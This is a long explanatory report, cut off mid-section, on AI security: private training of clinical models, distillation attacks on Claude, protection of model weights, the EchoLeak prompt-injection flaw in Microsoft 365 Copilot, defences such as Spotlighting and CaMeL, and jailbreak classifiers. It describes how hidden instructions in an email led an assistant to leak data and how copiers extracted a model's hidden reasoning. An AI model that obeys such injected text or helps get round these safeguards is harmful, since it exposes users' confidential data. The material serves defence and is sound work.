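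*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compares four ways of training a model with 1 billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The best method trained a "teacher" model with differential privacy, then a second model to imitate it. With ε between 4 and 6, this recovered up to 63 per cent of the performance of a model without privacy protection, and membership inference attacks did about as well as guessing. Losing more than a third of the performance would be hard to accept in a hospital, though the result shows that some useful learning is possible.

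*PrivMedChat* (2026) applies differential privacy throughout the training of a medical chatbot, including the stage that uses human preferences. By default it protects individual training examples, but it notes that health care may need protection for a whole patient or conversation. Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each, and doctors often copy text from one note to the next. If a developer guaranteed ε = 2 for each note, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes could weaken to ε = 28. The developer can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record when clipping, but must then add more noise or accept a less accurate model.

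### Privacy auditing and the limits of the guarantee

Many organisations choose a large ε to keep their results accurate. Kulynych writes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that machine learning researchers informally accept values below 10. Near and Darais considered values up to 1 conservative and warned that larger ones may give no meaningful privacy, depending on the situation.

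A developer can check the guarantee by privacy auditing, which Vassilev and colleagues recommend alongside the theory. The developer adds artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and keeps similar ones out. After training, an auditor attacks the model to find out which canaries it has seen. The bound on membership inference then works in reverse:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the auditor detects 30 per cent of the included canaries with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ε must be at least about 3.4. If the auditor used enough canaries to rule out luck, a supplier's claim of ε = 2 would then be wrong, perhaps because of a programming error. Newer audit methods need only one training run rather than many. An audit that finds little leakage proves less, because a better attack might find more. The true ε lies between the audit's estimate and the accountant's calculation.

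Even with auditing and tighter accounting, differential privacy does not stop attacks it was not designed to stop. It does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that several attempts to use it against property inference failed. For example, the share of patients with a certain condition barely changes when one record is removed, so a differentially private model can still reveal it. A clinic that wants to keep such figures secret needs another control.

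### Unlearning and output filters

Machine unlearning removes a person's data from a model after training. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without the data, either from the beginning or from a version saved before training on that data. This removes the data's influence but takes a lot of computation for a large model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead, which takes less computation but gives a weaker assurance that nothing remains. Either way, unlearning protects only the people whose data the developer removes, and it cannot retract information that has already leaked or copies of the model that others have downloaded.

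An operator can also block any output that repeats training text word for word. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Ippolito and others warn that preventing verbatim memorisation gives "a false sense of privacy". A medical model can reveal that a patient has HIV through a paraphrase or the name of a drug, and a filter that looks for exact matches would miss both. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters and unlearning are still useful for models already trained without differential privacy.

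### How to judge a privacy claim

In March 2025, NIST published guidelines to help organisations assess suppliers' claims that their software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a dataset. The final version (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) kept the draft's main framework, a pyramid in which each layer depends on those below it. The draft puts ε and the unit of privacy at the top, the correctness of the algorithm and the security of the system below them, and access control and the way the organisation collects data at the bottom. If someone steals the original records, the model's privacy guarantee does not protect the people in them.

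A hospital considering a private model should therefore ask for ε, δ and the unit they apply to, since ε = 2 per patient is a much stronger guarantee than ε = 2 per note. It should also ask how the supplier calculated the figures and whether anyone has audited them. Suppliers may not have the answers ready. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations using differential privacy often do not fully disclose their guarantees, and proposed a standard label for them.

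The guidelines do not set one acceptable value of ε. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist who worked on them, says there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness. He adds that small groups stand out more in data and may need more noise. Patients with rare diseases therefore have the most to gain from differential privacy, but a model trained with it is likely to learn the least about their conditions.

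## Copying and theft of models: query limits and protection of weights

Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, in which an outsider queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a similar one. An intruder or an employee can also steal the file of weights, which gives them the exact model rather than an approximation.

Copying a model through queries and stealing its weights both make other attacks easier. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because someone who knows a model's weights and architecture can use the stronger white-box methods. A thief with a copy of a bank's fraud detector can use a private computer to search for inputs that fool it, and the bank sees none of the failed attempts. Someone who has a language model's weights can also remove its safeguards by further training, and the developer cannot recall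 the weights.

### How much an answer gives away

Suppose a lender uses 20 facts about each applicant to estimate the probability p of default, with the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b,

where x is the list of facts, w holds 20 weights and b is one more number. A customer who is told p exactly learns one equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable queries reveal the whole model. If the lender answers only "approve" or "decline", each reply carries at most one bit of information. Finding 21 numbers to a precision of ten binary digits each then takes at least 210 queries, and usually far more.

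A provider can slow extraction by rounding the model's confidence scores or returning only a label. This also gives honest users less information, and a doctor may need to know whether a model is 51 or 99 per cent sure.

Nobody could solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive. But a competitor only needs a model that does well at valuable tasks such as programming. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

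### The copying of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

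Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that none of the three companies immediately responded to requests for comment. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against these companies and three others in a joint advisory. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation by saying that developers everywhere use it, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, but this does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

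Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, which outsiders cannot check. It also competes with the companies it named and argues that the case supports US limits on chip exports, which it favours. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when a White House official made a similar claim about that model in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it. The agencies' later advisory gives more detail, including which US models each company allegedly copied. Model providers face much the same defensive problem whoever was behind the accounts.

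### Rate limits, monitoring and changed outputs

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. If someone copying a model needs 10 million answers and each account may send 1,000 queries a day, the job would take about 27 years with one account but about ten hours with 24,000. In the February case, the average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in legitimate use. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries. Limits should work better for a hospital or bank that serves a few hundred known customers, because a stranger cannot easily open thousands of accounts there.

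Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts because screening for dangerous requests would miss most copying. A single request to analyse some data looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic's software checks for repeated wording, a narrow range of tasks and coordinated activity. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic. The agencies list other signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.

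Account checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It can also demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. It tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, because resellers soon replace banned accounts.

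The developer can also make the answers less useful for training. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable to a copier, so Claude now shows only a summary of it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover the full reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the material that precedes Claude's reasoning in a conversation, a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning.

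NSA, CISA and FBI go further and advise US developers to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers. This seems risky in high-stakes use. A hospital wrongly flagged as a copier would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas an open refusal would at least prompt a complaint. According to the same advisory, the companies doing the copying already test the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures.

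Copying continued despite the February defences. In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can measure only the copying it detects. If the number of exchanges also fell by 90 per cent, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect 15 million, about as many as all three companies had collected by February.

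The new controls also affect honest customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the software blocks. At an error rate just under 0.1 per cent, a service that handles 10 million legitimate requests a day could block nearly 10,000 of them.

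Copying can also expose customers' data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot kept some of the answers for training. It says the forwarded material included passwords and internal company documents. An organisation that sends confidential records to an outside model should therefore find out whether its supplier passes them on.

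### RAND's five security levels

Account checks and query limits do not stop someone who breaks into the developer's computers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues dealt with that threat in a 2024 report on securing model weights for RAND, a US policy research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should withstand:

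| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Upper end of the attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
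| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those bodies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A system at one of the first four levels should probably stop the attackers listed, but a level 5 system only "could plausibly" do so. A first draft of detailed requirements for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

The levels describe attackers, so the measures needed for each level can change. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach the highest level and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Controls that once stopped a lone professional may not stop one with a capable AI agent.

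### How developers protect weights

The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to keep fewer copies of them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is likely to become rarer. If the weights exist only in a few data centres, the developer has fewer machines to guard and fewer people who need access.

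Limiting how fast data can leave a secure network slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, sending out the whole file would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Ordinary answers are short text and need far less capacity, though a busy service would need a higher limit. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a storage device, so the developer must also restrict physical access.

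Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to examine and approve a request before an employee can copy the weights or change the access rules. This stops a single dishonest employee and an intruder who has taken over one account. It fails if two people conspire, or if the second person approves requests without reading them.

Encryption protects stored weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them at that stage too, inside a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read:

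1. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
2. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The model runs there, and only its answers come out.

A cloud provider's employee who copies the disk gets only encrypted data, but the weights may still leak through a flaw in approved software or a weakness in the processor. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that recovered simple neural networks from a device's electromagnetic emissions.

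Developers do not publish which RAND level they have reached, according to *Security*, but they do describe individual controls. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported more than 100, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. These were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which seems closest to RAND's level 3, though Anthropic did not claim that level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but that does not show the company has met them.

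### Insiders and suppliers

Controls on the weights do not stop an employee from revealing how the company builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of this knowledge. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent this, because the information is small enough for someone to remember or carry out in a pocket. Developers also need to restrict who attends sensitive meetings and who learns which details.

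Intruders can also get in through a supplier. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. A developer that relies on such software could lose internal messages or customer records this way, even if it keeps its weights on separate machines. An attacker could later use details from the messages to impersonate a colleague who approves access.

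### Legal duties to secure weights

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty is separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as medical devices. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

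The Act does not define "adequate", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code lists measures such as encrypting weights, restricting and logging access, vetting staff, and using confidential computing once it is feasible, but signatories may use others that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not cover models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

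California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation.

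The two regimes also differ on whether and how soon a developer must report a theft. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and it requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

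## Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak: limiting the damage from hidden instructions

Even when a model's weights are protected, an outsider may be able to use indirect prompt injection to reach the files the model can read on a user's behalf. This means hiding instructions in something the model reads. In 2025 researchers showed that this attack could work on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents.

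Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single email from outside could lead Copilot to disclose company data without an employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

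GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 with two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations treat the loss of confidentiality as serious. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the harm could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker might alter some data.

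There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Three days after the disclosure, the US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, but outsiders cannot verify this.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw itself, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not have to do anything. The public entry does not describe the fix, but in a July account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) explains how it generally handles such reports. For example, after a researcher showed that data could leak through images in an assistant's answers, the company blocked that route and then similar ones, such as certain untrusted links.

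Microsoft already ran a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and removed some links from Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past both defences.

Simon Willison, a programmer who popularised the term prompt injection, describes EchoLeak as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen other products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). He blames a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. If an operator removes any one of these, an attacker can no longer use hidden instructions to steal files this way.

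### One channel for instructions and data

Hidden instructions work because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, as Hines, Lopez and colleagues explain in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The operator cannot just remove a document's influence because, as Microsoft points out, a model is given text so that the text may affect its answer.

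Many security specialists compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a similar flaw in database software. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues against the comparison because it could lead people to expect a similar cure. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately. The database handles the two differently, so it never treats the data as a command, whatever the data contains.

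A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a programmer to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's request. Training and special markers can teach the model to treat instructions and data differently, but they are additions to a technology that was not built to make this distinction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

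The NCSC article proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its higher privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. If they cannot repair a language model, they have to design the rest of the system assuming that someone will eventually deceive the model.

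OpenAI also conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the NCSC's argument applies only to the model itself. Attacks could still become rare enough for some operators to accept the risk, and other software could provide the separation between instructions and data that the model lacks.

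### Making the model harder to deceive

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following hidden instructions. Microsoft calls most of these probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does.

Microsoft's Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The simplest version puts randomly chosen markers before and after the text. A second inserts a special character between the words, and a third rewrites the whole text in a standard code that the model can read. In each version, the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The model may still obey it, and the versions differ in how much they interfere with the task.

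Trust-order training teaches a model that instructions from the developer and the system operator outrank the user's, and that text from third parties should not redirect it at all. OpenAI trains its models on attacks from an automated red-teaming agent. It also trains them to keep completing legitimate tasks, because otherwise a model could learn to ignore useful information in documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model kept to the order of trust in 99.99 per cent of tests in which a user tried to override higher-ranking instructions, and that it resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent.

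Detectors look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. Microsoft researchers also built TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity instead of the text. Lists of forbidden phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, as David C points out.

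Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public contests. In September 2026, an attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0 per cent chance with 15. Among other developers' models, the best had a 9.2 per cent attack success rate after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 per cent.

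Such rates depend heavily on the attacks in the benchmark. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder. It rose to 4.8 per cent in the September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. In July Opus 5 had also resisted every attack in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, attacks could still succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

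A harder test lets the attacker adapt. Late in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that adaptive attacks could defeat most published defences of this kind. Anthropic now uses an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 programming scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then makes 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts without detectors | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with detectors | Scenarios with at least one success |
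|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

The detectors stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but a persistent attacker still got through in nearly half the scenarios. Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker seldom knows the exact set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The order of the models is surprising and evidently shows that greater capability does not guarantee greater resistance, since Sonnet 5 is cheaper and less capable than the other two.

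Buyers may struggle to compare suppliers. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of environment, OpenAI for one, and Google for none.

A success rate is also hard to turn into an estimate of harm. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 companies whose assistants each have a 0.1 per cent chance of following its instructions. If the outcomes were independent, about one company would lose data. But many companies use the same model, so an email that works on one assistant will probably work on others. Most of an attacker's emails may therefore get nothing, while one may take data from many companies. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

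### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task needs. This reduces what an attacker gains by deceiving the model, although it doesn't make the model harder to deceive. An assistant with all of an employee's permissions can open every file the employee can, including many unrelated to the current question. An operator can restrict which files the assistant reads, which actions it takes and whom it can contact. In Microsoft 365, for example, a company can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so no wording in an email can override them.

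The right amount of access can change during a task. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, while reading a referral letter from outside, a hospital's assistant could extract the patient's details but could not open other patients' records or send messages, because the hospital would not let the letter's sender do those things.

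This makes the assistant less useful. A doctor may want it to compare the letter with the patient's history, which requires access to both. In such cases the operator can allow access but block the ways data could leave, for instance by preventing the assistant from loading outside images or writing to unknown addresses.

The operator can also ask for the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This works well when the user reads each draft, but people who see approval requests all day start approving them without reading them.

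The operator can also give trusted and untrusted text to different models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model that can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model stores its summary of an email under a label, and the privileged model can use that label to have the software display the summary without reading the summary itself.

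By June 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and other organisations had published a set of such designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes their view that an agent should not be able to carry out arbitrary tasks.

### How CaMeL sends a document

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, extends Willison's two-model design with checks on the data. Willison describes how it would handle a user's request to send Bob the document Bob asked for at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

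1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where they came from and who may read them.
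3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address in a fixed format. The privileged model never sees them.
4. The interpreter fetches the document. Each value inherits the tags of the values it came from, so the address still counts as information from the notes.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the operator's policy, which might allow only trusted recipients who may read the document. If Bob qualifies, it sends the email. If not, it can refuse or ask the user.

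Someone who tampers with the notes cannot make the assistant forward the user's other emails, because the program has no such step and the notes cannot add one. They could still make the quarantined model return a false address. Under Willison's original design, the document would then go to a stranger. CaMeL's last step can stop this, because the policy does not allow the stranger's address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

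*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The privileged model writes the plan using only the user's request and the trusted descriptions of the tools. The untrusted data that the tools return can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a branch, even if hidden text in it deceives the quarantined model.

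The guarantee does not make the quarantined model's answers true. Whoever wrote a report may still be able to distort the summary a user asks for. Stopping data from reaching the wrong person depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model with them off.

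Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that only two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, a case the designers had excluded from their guarantee. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which the benchmark's automatic scoring counted as a successful attack.

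### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how many harmless tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. But when *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the published software, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.

Part of the difference may come from the set-up. An ordinary agent can see a tool's output before deciding how to use it, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. AgentDojo does not supply these descriptions by default. Peters-Gill and colleagues added them and tested five models on a different set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average,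 and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The drop seems to be smaller with better planners, but it is still considerable.

Some tasks do not suit this design, however capable the model is. If the user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual, the plan depends on the manual's text, which the privileged model must not read.

### Successors in 2026

CaMeL works best with tools that have a clear meaning, such as "send email". An agent that controls a computer through its screen mostly clicks, and a click may close a window or delete a file depending on where it lands. The agent also normally looks at the screen before each move, which CaMeL does not let the planner do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write branches for what the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. A quarantined model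 then looks at the screen and reports which case applies. These plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

The design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker still cannot add steps but can try "branch steering", in which a misleading picture or button makes the quarantined model choose the wrong branch. Policies like those for email help little here because a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, and found weaknesses in both.

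Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, address a different limitation. CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may do an hour's work before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all possible paths, to look for violations. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network:

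AG(isolated ⇒ approved),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The team can also require that something eventually happens, for instance that the agent closes every ticket it opens, which CaMeL's own policies cannot easily express. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the privileged model uses it to write a better plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also leaves CaMeL to check anything that nobody can know until the program runs, such as the actual recipient of an email.

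Peters-Gill and colleagues studied groups of agents that assign work to one another and found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group. One agent may summarise an untrusted document and put the summary in its request to a second agent. The second agent treats the request as coming from its user, so any instructions hidden in the summary count as trusted. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They proved that if agents can freely pass results to one another and any tool in the group returns untrusted data, some request can cause this failure.

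Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the tags travel with the data from agent to agent. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up. They left out the policies, so these success rates reflect only the separation:

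| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The extra protection lowered the task completion rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points, on top of the drop CaMeL had already caused. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the newest models no longer need such designs, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model and adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

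### What remains for the operator

Few operators can rebuild a commercial assistant around CaMeL, but they can monitor their existing one. David C recommends logging the assistant's tool use and possibly everything it reads and writes. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. The logs will contain confidential material, so they need the same protection as the files.

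The NCSC article also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their products reduce the risk. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

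## Constitutional Classifiers: screening inputs and outputs for misuse

In a jailbreak, unlike in indirect prompt injection, the attacker is the language model's user, who may, for example, want help making a chemical weapon. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues class this as misuse. They define misuse by the restriction the user gets around, not by the harm that might follow, because much the same methods work whatever the forbidden subject is.

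Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training covers fewer kinds of input than a capable model can understand. Some developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its version, Constitutional Classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. A novice making a weapon has to complete many steps and can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers to ten questions and has a 60 per cent chance with each, about the rate the most successful tester reached. If the chances were independent, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). This probably overstates the defence's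 strength, since a real attacker can ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. The developer turns it into a classifier in four steps:

1. Staff write down which kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is allowed and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
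2. A language model without refusal training writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
4. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples, together with harmless requests from contractors, until it can tell the two kinds apart.

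When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The rules about permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions, because with prohibitions alone the classifier would learn to block almost anything that mentions chemistry.

The first version used two classifiers. One screened the user's request before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the model once the estimate passed a threshold. Users did not have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but the system could not withdraw text it had already shown them.

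In a sample of the testers' prompts, 14 per cent succeeded against a model that had only its refusal training. The input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and the input and output classifiers together cut it to 0.5 per cent.

### What the first version stopped

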